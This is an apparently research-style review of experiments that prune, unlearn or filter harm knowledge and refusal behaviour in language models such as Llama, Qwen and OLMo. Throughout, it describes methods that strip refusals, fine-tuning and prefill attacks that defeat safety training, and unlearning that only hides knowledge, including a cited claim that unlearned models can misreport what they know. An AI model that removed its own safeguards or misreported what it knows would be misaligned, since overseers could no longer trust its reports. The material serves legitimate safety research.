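In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the explanation weights did far more damage. Explanation quality fell from 4.6 to 1.2 and the refusal rate from 0.85 to 0.23, while the TriviaQA score only slipped from 0.68 to 0.67. It looks as though the model's good conduct collapsed along with its understanding of harm, while its other abilities survived.

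However, the coherence of the model's answers to harmful requests had fallen from 0.72 to 0.23, and their harmfulness score was only 0.03. It neither refused nor helped, because it had mostly stopped producing sensible text on the subject. Even when asked whether harmless requests were harmful, it gave a clear "yes" or "no" only 38 percent of the time. A model in this state cannot be used to test whether a disposition to avoid harm can survive the loss of the understanding of harm.

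Deleting refusal while leaving moral judgment intact should be easier than the reverse, because other experiments had already done it. The researchers used two methods. The smaller deletion removed the weights that most suppress harmful answers, which are at the opposite end of the ranking for generating harm. The larger one followed an older procedure by Boyi Wei and colleagues and removed about 2,600 times as many weights.

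Both deletions damaged the models' judgment of harm, but in different ways. After the larger deletion, Qwen labeled only 18 percent of harmful requests as harmful. Llama labeled 99 percent of them as harmful, but also 63 percent of harmless requests, up from 2 percent. The smaller deletion had milder versions of the same effects.

Qwen's explanations after the larger deletion were fluent but absurd. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, it answered that "pirate software" was ambiguous and could refer to games about pirates. The reason it gave against helping to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, was that the project would be expensive and take a long time. This looks much more like a loss of value knowledge than losing the word "yes" does. But the model also lost most of its refusals, so it isn't an example of good conduct surviving without that knowledge.

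Pruning may have damaged the models' knowledge of harm because it deleted more than was needed to remove refusal, rather than because refusal and that knowledge are hard to separate. Reblitz-Richardson used a much narrower edit, which stopped the weights of a single layer from writing anything along the refusal direction. Afterward, probes read moral content from the model's activations as accurately as before, and the effective number of dimensions in the moral subspace did not change. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different models and different tests of knowledge.

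### A double dissociation nobody claimed

The model without detection weights scores 50 percent on judgment and refuses 81 percent of harmful requests. The model with the smaller refusal deletion scores 81.5 percent on judgment and refuses 4 percent. Under the same-task comparison that Shallice recommends, each model does better than the other on one of the two tasks. On the numbers alone, this is a double dissociation between judging harm and refusing to help with it.

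Orgad and colleagues rightly do not claim that judging harm and refusing harmful requests can each be removed without the other. A score of 50 percent from a model that always answers "no" isn't good evidence of lost judgment, and an 81 percent refusal rate on harmful requests isn't good evidence of selective refusal without the rate on harmless ones. The contrast also depends on how refusal was removed. It mostly disappears after the larger refusal deletion, which left judgment accuracy at 53 percent, barely better than in the model without detection weights.

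The researchers do claim a double dissociation between generating harmful content and refusing to generate it. In Llama, deleting the generation weights cut the harmfulness score of answers from 0.55 to 0.04 when the researchers bypassed refusal, while the refusal rate rose from 0.85 to 0.99. The smaller deletion, of the refusal weights, lowered the refusal rate to 0.06, and the model's answers scored 0.73 for harmfulness.

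Orgad and colleagues show that a model can lose the ability to produce a harmful response and keep the ability to refuse, or the reverse. Both abilities are distinct from knowing what is harmful. For example, a model that can no longer devise an embezzlement scheme but still declines to provide one has lost a skill. It can still recognize the request as embezzlement, so its refusal doesn't show that a model can behave well without knowing what is harmful.

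The dissociation itself also calls for caution. A model that doesn't refuse a direct request usually helps with it, so a single tendency to comply could push the two scores in opposite directions. Sets of weights taken from opposite ends of the same ranking also can't overlap, so their lack of overlap isn't evidence for the dissociation.

The best evidence that deleting the generation weights does more than make a model refuse more often comes from models that also lost their refusal weights. If more refusals were the only effect, removing them should have brought the harmful answers back. In Qwen2.5-14B, harmfulness remained 95 percent lower than in a model that had lost only its refusal weights, and the TriviaQA score fell by no more than five points. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the reduction was only 12 percent with the same limit on the drop in TriviaQA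 score.

The two abilities also differ in where their weights are. To remove refusals as effectively as the full deletion, the researchers needed to prune weights in only five to seven consecutive layers, depending on the model. In Llama these were layers 11 to 15 of 32. No comparably narrow band worked for removing the ability to generate harm. The published search for narrow bands measured only how harmful the answers were, so it is unknown whether pruning refusal in those few layers also damages judgment. If pruning only those layers leaves judgment intact, the absurd explanations about pirates were a side effect of deleting weights in the other layers.

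### Why Qwen and Llama differ

Orgad and colleagues could not delete harm detection from Llama-3.1-8B without damaging its other abilities. As they removed more of its supposed detection weights, its accuracy on the yes/no questions, its TriviaQA score and the coherence of its answers fell together until all three collapsed. They conclude that Llama's detection of harm is deeply entangled with its basic handling of language.

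This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding, from swapping activations, that Llama's refusals draw on moral content about as broadly as its judgments do. In both studies, Llama was the model whose abilities were hard to separate. But the studies measured different things, and neither result explains the other.

Size is another possible explanation. The Qwen model had 14 billion weights and the Llama model had 8 billion, and Orgad and colleagues found that larger models are easier to prune selectively. Among Qwen models, they could not separate the generation of harm from general ability at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion they could do so only with a significant loss of general ability, and the separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. They did not try to delete detection from a smaller Qwen model. If they had failed there too, that would suggest that size explains the difference between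 Qwen and Llama.

The method may also be unreliable. At Orgad's talk, an audience member suggested that the contrast between Qwen and Llama might come from inconsistent measurement rather than from how their developers had trained them. The questioner proposed running the same deletions on several sizes of each model to see whether the results were consistent within each family. Orgad agreed that this would be more convincing, and said the group had wanted to include a 32-billion-weight model but had found the experiments too heavy. The published comparison still has only one model from each family.

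If detecting harm is part of Llama's basic handling of language, deleting weights cannot produce the missing case in that model, because deleting enough to remove its judgment of harm would also leave it unable to write a coherent refusal.

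## Training a model to forget ethical concepts

Orgad and colleagues could not delete Llama's ability to judge harm without badly damaging its ability to use language. Unlearning might separate these abilities better, because it keeps training the model while removing the knowledge, so the weights can adjust to preserve everything else. Researchers have used it to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and Harry Potter, but nobody appears to have published a study of how a model behaves after unlearning ethical concepts. In the nearest studies, researchers removed dangerous facts, changed individual moral verdicts, or trained models to stop refusing requests.

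### How unlearning works

The simplest method needs a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of what to keep. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the objective as

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget and L_retain are the model's losses on the two sets, and training adjusts the weights to make L small. Because of the minus sign, L falls when the model predicts the forget set worse. α sets how much performance on the retain set counts.

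Without the second term, training would only increase the loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so training could keep improving the score by destroying everything the model has learned. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that this approach often destroys unrelated knowledge.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations instead of its predictions. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give the usual form of its two losses, which the method adds up over the tokens of each text and averages over texts:

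L_forget = ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

Here M(t) is the list of activations that the model in training produces at one layer for token t, and M₀(t) is the original model's list. The direction u is random and has length 1, and c sets how far to push activations along it. Training minimizes L_forget + α L_retain, which moves activations for hazardous text toward a meaningless point and keeps those for ordinary text near their original values. Later layers then get little usable information from the hazardous text.

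A random direction is very unlikely to represent a concept by chance. A bound in *Beyond Forgetting* implies that, in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has at least a 98 percent chance of having a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05 with any given concept direction.

RMU may hide knowledge more than it removes it. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis by Andy Arditi in which much of RMU's effect came from noise injected when the model detected a hazardous context. If RMU worked this way on ethics, the model would still have to detect moral content to trigger the noise, so the method would work only if part of the model's value knowledge survived.

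### Erasing a whole concept

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, give the model something definite to become. Their method, ELM, asks how the original model would continue a text if a novice had written it, and how it would continue the same text if an expert had. It then trains the model toward

P_new(X) ∝ P(X) × (P(X | novice) / P(X | expert))^η

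P(X) is the original probability of a text X, and η sets the strength of the change. The change shifts probability from words that an expert would be more likely to write to words that a novice would be more likely to write.

Suppose someone applied this to ethics, using a sentence that begins "Taking money from the till is." The original model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 and "risky" 0.4. With a prompt describing the author as someone who understands ethics, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With a prompt describing the author as someone who doesn't, they are 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, "wrong" gets 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and "risky" gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. These become about 0.09 and 0.91 when scaled to add up to one.

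ELM also uses a retain set and, for smaller models, an extra loss that keeps the text fluent. Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU on two benchmarks of four-choice questions. WMDP, built by Li and colleagues, tests hazardous knowledge, and MMLU tests broad general knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both.

| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
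| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 49.4% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 33.3% | 57.2% |

RMU and ELM both did well on Zephyr, but RMU did worse than ELM on Llama, removing less of the biology knowledge and far more of everything else. The retain set is essential. When Gandikota and colleagues trained Zephyr with ELM but left out the retain loss, its general knowledge score fell to 23.6 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

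ELM would be risky to use on ethics because it asks the model to write as a "novice." A novice in virology just lacks knowledge, but a model asked to write as someone with no knowledge of right and wrong may produce a callous villain. Training on that text would teach the model a bad character, so if it then behaved badly, researchers couldn't tell whether the loss of knowledge was the cause. A prompt describing a visitor who has never heard of moral rules might be safer, but researchers would have to read the resulting text to find out.

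### Knowing how, knowing that, and refusing

A model asked to help with embezzlement may know how to hide the transfers, know that the scheme wrongs the employer, and have a habit of declining to write the plan. Unlearning studies have targeted all three, sometimes under similar names, but only the knowledge that the scheme is wrong is value knowledge.

Most work on removing dangerous knowledge from models targets technical know-how, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP benchmark to test whether malicious use has been prevented. A model that has forgotten how to culture a pathogen is safer because it can't explain how, but it may still recognize that releasing one would be terrible. Gandikota and colleagues erased bioweapons knowledge from a Zephyr model and printed one of its answers. Asked about virus genomes and vaccine development, the model wrote something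 muddled about viruses and then, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue." One sample proves little, but this model still produced a warning about danger after losing the virology, although the warning was about vaccines.

Removing practical knowledge from a model can also make it worse at recognizing harm. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to identify similar flaws in a new setting. It might then help someone break into a server because it no longer recognizes what the request would do. Its behavior would get worse even though its knowledge of right and wrong had not changed.

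*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) comes closer to value knowledge. Methods for editing facts can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and Ripa and Davies adapted them to more than 1,200 moral judgments. One edit makes cheating on an exam illustrate "creativity" instead of "dishonesty," and another makes keeping promises demonstrate "self-rigidity" instead of "reliability." Most of the experiments used GPT2-XL, a model from 2019.

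The edits nearly always worked on the exact sentence. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the model also gave the new verdict for 86 percent of reworded actions. With ROME, which rewrites weights in a single layer, it did so for only 27 percent. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral reasoning may be spread more widely through a model than facts are. They also give a simpler explanation for ROME's low score, which is that ROME ties each edit to the words for the action, and a reworded action no longer contains them.

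Ripa and Davies tested only judgments, so whether conduct followed the edited judgments is unknown. GPT2-XL would have been a poor subject for testing conduct, since it merely continues text and has not been trained to refuse requests. Someone could make the same edit in a chat model and ask it for help smuggling notes into an exam. A refusal would be interesting, but it would not show value-consistent behavior surviving the removal of value knowledge, because the edit gives the model a wrong verdict about cheating but leaves it the concept of dishonesty, which it can apply to everything else. Some of the edits hardly concern right and wrong, such as one that changes the stated benefit of funding wildlife conservation from protecting biodiversity to protecting tourism.

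Refusals are the easiest of the three to train away. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, collected a model's own refusals on one topic and used them as the forget set. They trained with negative preference optimization:

L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives refusal y to request x, π₀ is the original model's probability, β is a positive constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. As the refusal becomes very unlikely, the loss approaches zero and training changes the model less. The method therefore does less damage to the model than raising the ordinary training loss without limit.

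The table gives refusal rates before and after Mushtaq and colleagues unlearned refusals on prompts they classed as safety.

| Prompts | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94% | 37% | 98% | 18% |
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 93% | 13% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 62% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 17% | 42% | 33% |
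| Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 71% |
| Benign | 42% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 10.5% |

Training on one topic removed refusals on several others, while MMLU scores fell by about one point or less. Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, a term that usually refers to a model giving malicious answers in areas unrelated to its training. They measured only refusals, so their result is narrower than the term implies. Before the training, Mistral's refusal rate was 52 points higher on safety prompts than on benign ones. Afterwards, the gap was about 2 points. The two sets of prompts don't match in topic, but very little selective refusal seems to have survived.

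Adding refusals from the other topics to the retain set helped unevenly. Mistral's refusal rate returned to 69.5 percent on cybersecurity prompts but reached only 56.5 percent on bias prompts. An experiment on value knowledge cannot use this remedy, because training on those refusals would directly reward the model for continuing to refuse. Continued refusals would then not be evidence that the behavior can survive without the knowledge.

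### Choosing what to forget

The ETHICS benchmark is an obvious source for a forget set. Its items cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgment, and usually pair a short scenario with a label. An item might describe a cashier who takes money from the till and label the act wrong.

Raising the loss on the whole item would also make the model worse at predicting tills, cashiers and money. Raising it only on the label avoids this, but the model could meet the objective just by no longer producing the word "wrong" in that position. The pruned Qwen model that answered "no" to everything had the same weakness. A better forget set would contain many passages that explain in different words why the cashier acted badly, and the retain set would describe the same events without evaluating them. The model could do well on both sets only by losing the evaluation that distinguishes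 them.

Existing methods may not work well with forget and retain sets this similar. Li and colleagues collected retain sets specific to biology and cybersecurity but got better results with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because training on a similar retain set could restore what the model had just unlearned. With Wikitext, however, their method removed too much, including introductory virology and computer security. Wikitext would cause another problem when unlearning ethics, because its articles about wars, crimes and reformers are full of moral judgments. Researchers would have to remove those judgments first, or the retain set would preserve the knowledge that the forget set is meant to remove.

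Then there is the vocabulary. "Steal" describes taking someone's property without permission, and it usually also condemns the act. A model needs the description to follow a detective story. "Promise" is harder to divide, because whoever makes a promise takes on an obligation to keep it. A model that knew people say "I promise" but had no idea that this commits them to anything would not understand the word. (Philosophers call words that describe and evaluate at once thick concepts, and they disagree about whether the two parts can be separated at all.)

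The researcher has to decide how much of each word's meaning to keep, because whatever remains could explain why the model still refuses. Its refusals may depend on the law if it still knows that the law punishes theft, or on victims' distress if it still knows that people are upset when someone robs them. Removing all of this would remove much of what the model knows about people. A sensible compromise is to remove the explicit moral content first, then the legal and social facts in later versions of the model, and to check refusals after each step.

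Isolating a behavior for removal is no easier than isolating a set of words. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trains models to stop deceiving people and measures any resulting loss of ability in harmless situations, such as keeping a surprise or staying in character. A surprise party and a fraud both involve hiding the truth, and the difference depends on what the people involved would want.

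### No clear boundary around ethics

Ethics is harder to separate from other text than the subjects of earlier unlearning work. Moral judgments appear in novels, product reviews and arguments about parking, often without any moral vocabulary. Harry Potter, by contrast, contains names that occur almost nowhere else. Hazardous biology has its own journals and keywords, so Li and colleagues could assemble a forget set from research papers. Their method still damaged neighboring knowledge, and Gandikota and colleagues name deeply interconnected concepts as the most significant challenge for their unlearning method, ELM.

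Barez and colleagues argue more broadly that removing targeted knowledge cannot reliably change a model's alignment with human values. They distinguish a piece of knowledge, such as a single fact, from a capability, which arises when a model combines many pieces. After unlearning removes a capability, the model may rebuild it from the knowledge that remains, as when it reconstructs a security exploit from ordinary programming concepts. They think alignment emerges from a model's broader knowledge and capabilities in the same way.

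Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild removed knowledge from what remains. Their argument is about correcting a model's values and does not rest on an experiment with ethical concepts, but it fits the problem with concept erasure, where a model could recompute a moral verdict from the remaining facts. If they are right, good conduct should often survive a narrow removal of ethical knowledge. That conduct would still depend on value knowledge that the forget set had missed, so it would not be a case of value-consistent behavior without value knowledge.

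Atil and colleagues' work on unlearning toxic language offers some indirect evidence that norms call for different methods than facts. The objective they used for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent, while one aimed at a separate toxicity direction in each of nine layers reduced it by 6 to 24 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity directions of most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so targeting one layer would miss much of the signal. These results don't show that knowledge of norms is hard to remove, because a model can stop writing abusive text while still knowing which words are abusive.

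The depth of the layers that RMU changes may be a problem for removing ethical concepts too. Reblitz-Richardson reports that probes can detect moral content in the earliest layer of OLMo-2. RMU computes its loss at a single layer, and Li and colleagues updated only that layer and the two before it. Moral information in earlier layers would remain untouched, and later layers might be able to use it.

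The side effects of unlearning also go beyond refusal. *Beyond Forgetting* replaced RMU's random direction with one associated with truthful answers and had Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology and hacking. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 39.0 to 44.9 percent. When the method instead removed that direction from the activations for hazardous text, the score fell to 26.1 percent. Unlearning with a random direction left the score at 38.4 percent. All three models lost much of the hazardous knowledge, but their TruthfulQA scores differed by up to almost 19 points. The controls for side effects on refusal would therefore have to cover honesty too.

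### Wrong answers are not proof

A model that fails every moral question after unlearning may not have forgotten anything. If it answers nearly all yes/no questions incorrectly, reversing its answers would give a nearly perfect score, so the information must still be there. A model that had lost the knowledge should score at chance or say that it doesn't know. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues for a similar reason that low accuracy on a forget set is not enough, and that an unlearned model should also report truthfully what it still knows.

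Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. Let Y be the answer to a question and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

If unlearning has removed a fact from a model, someone who studied the weights would learn nothing about it. For example, if the model has unlearned when the World Health Organization was founded, the weights should give no hint of whether it was 1948 or 1949.

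Researchers can't calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so they estimate it by retraining. They first make the model unlearn facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of historical events. They then retrain it on four fifths of those facts and test it on the rest. Retraining can't teach the model facts it never sees, so if it now answers questions about them correctly, unlearning had only hidden them. The recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy on the unseen facts divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. If the two models scored 66 and 75 percent, the recovery rate would be 88 percent.

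For knowledge from pretraining, every method Deeb and Roger tested had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent when it left general performance mostly intact. Guessing inflates this measure somewhat, since a model without the knowledge would still get a quarter of four-choice questions right, but most of the knowledge clearly remained. Deeb and Roger also point out that probes fail on RMU models from which jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. This undermines probing as a test of removal. Li and colleagues had relied on that test, taking it as evidence of real removal that linear probes did only slightly better than chance on their unlearned models.

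Relearning tests can also make a model appear to recover knowledge it never had. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 predates these authors, so it had no knowledge of them to recover. Yet training on questions about some of these authors also improved its accuracy on questions about the others. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped with the answers, and in a relearning test this improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge.

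Long prompts can mislead in a similar way. Feng and colleagues optimized a prefix on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B that they had trained on hazardous-biology questions. Adding the prefix raised the ordinary model's accuracy on those questions from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, although that model had never unlearned anything. They estimate that a 100-token prefix can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to encode most of the answers it appears to recover.

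These problems would be much worse for ethics. Learning the date of one event doesn't help a model date another, but a model retrained on the wrongness of stealing and cheating could easily work out that embezzlement is wrong too, so its better answers about embezzlement might come from fresh learning. One remedy is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge and compare the two. Another is to retrain on text with no moral content. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model scored 29.9 percent on hazardous biology. After training on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4 percent, close to its 64.4 percent before unlearning. Five passages about gardening could hardly teach a model ethics, so a similar jump in moral judgment would be strong evidence that the knowledge had only been hidden. If there were no jump,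 that would be weaker evidence of removal, because Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually takes more examples when their format differs from the one used for unlearning.

If unlearning ethics made a model stop behaving well, a researcher could also retrain it on moral questions alone, without showing it any refusals. If its refusals then returned along with its moral judgments, its disposition to avoid harm had probably survived the unlearning. A model without safety training would again serve as the control.

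No current unlearning method seems likely to pass a strict relearning test on ethics. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned in pretraining are harder to remove than facts learned in later training. Value knowledge is in the harder group, since models such as OLMo-3 acquire it in pretraining. Filtering the training data would avoid the need to remove this knowledge, because the model would never acquire it.

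## Models that were never taught about harm

Knowledge that filtering has kept out of a model is harder to restore than knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two approaches on medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They blanked out medical words in one model's pretraining text, and applied the unlearning method RMU to another model that had been trained on those words. Then they retrained both on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as an ordinary model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed about a thirteenth as much text as the filtered one.

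Filtering is therefore the cleaner removal, but it answers a slightly different question. Erasing a concept from a finished model can show whether the model needs that concept to behave well now, while filtering can show whether a model needs it to learn to behave well. A model may need the concept during learning and still behave well after losing it.

Studies so far have left out harmful text, dangerous biology, medicine, and writing about AI. None of the ones below left out ethics.

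### How the knowledge gets back in

Filters miss some text, and a model can learn a surprising amount from the fragments that remain. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on. Moral remarks would be much harder to filter out than French because they turn up in all kinds of text.

Filtering training data word by word works better than dropping whole documents. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained with medical words blanked out did only as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they dropped whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

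A model can also infer what the filter removed. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They allowed text saying that drug B leads to heart failure, because patients ask about side effects, but classified text as harmful if it started from heart failure and named a drug to cause it. They pretrained small models without the harmful text and then taught them to refuse requests for it.

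The models refused direct requests, but 30.6 percent of attacks succeeded when the attacker supplied the start of the answer, and 43.2 percent succeeded after some harmless further training. The models had evidently learned to use the permitted facts in reverse. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect nearly stopped this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. Filtering out ethics would involve the same tradeoff, since a model could infer many moral judgments from the remaining facts.

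Safety training then puts some of the missing material back. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model whose developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text. They later trained a separate copy on the principles the model should follow and transferred what it had learned to the final model. Any example of an assistant declining a request also teaches the model which requests people consider harmful. Experimenters can't just skip safety training, because a model without it would probably refuse very little.

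### Pretraining on safe text alone

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, ran the best-known experiment on leaving harmful text out of training data. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher score, preferring to lose some harmless pages than to let harmful ones through. They trained one model with 1.7 billion weights on the raw text and another only on pages that scored 0.

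Further models were trained on the safe pages plus added material. The first addition was rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. The second was a set of dialogues, made from the worst pages, in which an assistant declines a harmful request and says why. The third, "moral education," recast those dialogues as articles about ethics.

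Maini and colleagues then gave all the models the same chat training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school math problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens refusals. The table gives the attack success rate after the math training.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
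| Rewritten unsafe pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that the model trained only on safe pages failed to learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen any. If they are right, removing a model's knowledge of harm would make it behave worse.

A rise of five points is weak evidence for that. The published results don't show how much scores vary between training runs, and a second run on the same text might easily have differed by a few points. Even ignoring that variation, the gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors on a test with 500 requests. A difference in general ability doesn't explain the gap, since the two models averaged 42.8 and 42.7 percent on standard benchmarks.

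The test also measures how well refusals last, which is different from whether a model can learn them. After safety training and before the math training, the standard and safety-pretrained models both complied with almost no harmful requests, though the published comparison at that stage omits the model trained on only safe pages. By then every model had studied many examples of what to refuse, so none was ignorant of harm when tested. The later rise in compliance may mean that a model loses its refusals faster if it sees harmful material late in training.

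More importantly, pages that score 0 contain a lot of value knowledge. A lesson on sharing fairly or a biography of a reformer would pass the filter. The filter mostly removed descriptions of harm and left in most of people's views about it. Ordinary web text was also enough to produce the moral directions that Yu and colleagues found in pretrained models.

The last row of the table looks more relevant to value knowledge, because the moral education articles explain why things are wrong. Maini and colleagues think these articles helped the model begin to internalize principles. But the articles also added text about declining harmful requests, and no model was trained on an equal amount of extra refusals instead, so the further drop of 5.1 points could come from the explanations or just from more practice at declining.

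*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared models that started receiving the rewritten pages and refusals at the beginning of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, after 60 percent, or never. Under ordinary text generation, the model that never received them and saw only safe text was the least safe. This was true even before any chat training, so neither the safety training nor the math complicates the result. The experiment shows that adding refusals and explanations helps, but it had no model trained on raw text, so it can't show whether removing harmful pages hurts.

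Sam and colleagues also trained probes to separate safe from harmful text using the models' last layer. The probes did better the earlier the additions began, so models with longer exposure to material about harm represented it more clearly. But ordinary generation was often safest when the additions began after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn shallow rules of thumb if safety lessons begin before it has learned language well.

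### Marking harm instead of removing it

Maini and colleagues also tried to make the model's recognition of harm explicit. They inserted a special token, a harmfulness tag, at a random 5 percent of positions in unsafe pretraining text and never in safe text. The model therefore learned to predict the tag near harmful content, and the probability it assigned to the tag served as a running estimate of how harmful the text was.

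A search method called SafeBeam uses that estimate. It keeps several possible continuations of an answer, checks how likely the tag would be to come next in each, and throws away the half with the highest probabilities. With the tag in pretraining, attack success after the math fell to about 8 percent. It was about 30 percent when a model with standard pretraining met the tag only in later tuning. (That model may also have lacked the rewritten pages and refusals, so the timing of the tag may not deserve all the credit.)

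The model recognizes harm, and SafeBeam supplies the disposition to avoid it. A model with no motive to avoid harm could therefore behave well with SafeBeam, but one that couldn't recognize harm would get no benefit, because SafeBeam would discard continuations more or less at random.

Li, Tang and colleagues point out that a randomly placed tag may come before the harmful passage it is supposed to mark. In their method, a verdict follows every short stretch of text, and the text ends whenever the verdict is "Unsafe," so the model learns both to judge and to stop. A model trained with verdicts throughout pretraining caught 91.2 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4 percent for a model trained with them only after pretraining. It also kept giving verdicts more reliably under attack.

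This is decent evidence that better recognition of harm can improve a model's behavior when developers deliberately connect the two, but we can infer little from it about whether ordinary refusals depend on recognition in the same way. The connection was fairly easy to break. When an attacker controlled both the fine-tuning and the way the model generated text, training on harmful answers raised attack success from 7 to 79.5 percent. It is unknown whether the model could still recognize harm after this training.

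The same study retested the model that Maini and colleagues had released. The model refused nearly all direct harmful requests and had resisted fine-tuning on harmless math. But after deliberate fine-tuning on harmful answers, attacks succeeded more than 75 percent of the time, and still more than 60 percent of the time with SafeBeam.

### Toxic text and detoxified models

Developers filtered for toxic language long before they filtered for dangerous requests. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that extra pretraining on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, though prompts could still bring it out. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic pretraining text also made models worse at identifying toxicity.

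Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether that loss makes toxicity harder to control later. Their argument begins with geometry. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. For a feature *i* with direction vᵢ of length 1, they define entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features *j*

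A feature's entanglement is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between it and any other feature. In tiny models with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in training was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has read little toxic text will have a representation of toxicity that overlaps with those of unrelated features. Pushing activations away from toxicity will then disturb those features as well.

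To test this in language models, they pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. The toxic share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, with two training runs for each. They then used probes on the attention heads to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones. The probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25 percent toxic text than in the clean one, but the model with toxic text had more heads whose probes were very accurate.

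The effect on behavior was much larger. The table shows how toxic the models' continuations of prompts from the ToxiGen dataset were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean pretraining | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
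| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. The comparison under strong steering overstates the toxic-trained model's advantage, because strong steering damaged that model's general language ability more, raising its prediction loss to 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. But with medium steering, the toxic-trained model had a toxicity of 8.2 and a loss of 2.85, both lower than the clean model's under strong steering.

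Before any treatment, the model with more exposure to toxicity behaved worse. Knowledge of what abuse sounds like did not by itself prevent abuse, much as OLMo-3's moral judgments did not preserve its refusals. The model's behavior improved only when someone used that knowledge.

In the steering experiments, the researcher used directions found with probes, so steering should work better in a model where probes work better, whether or not the model's own conduct depends on recognizing toxicity. The preference training is more informative because it uses no probes. DPO, which trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones, reduced toxicity by 22 points in one model and by less than 3 in the other. This fits the idea that a model learns to avoid something more easily when it already represents that thing clearly.

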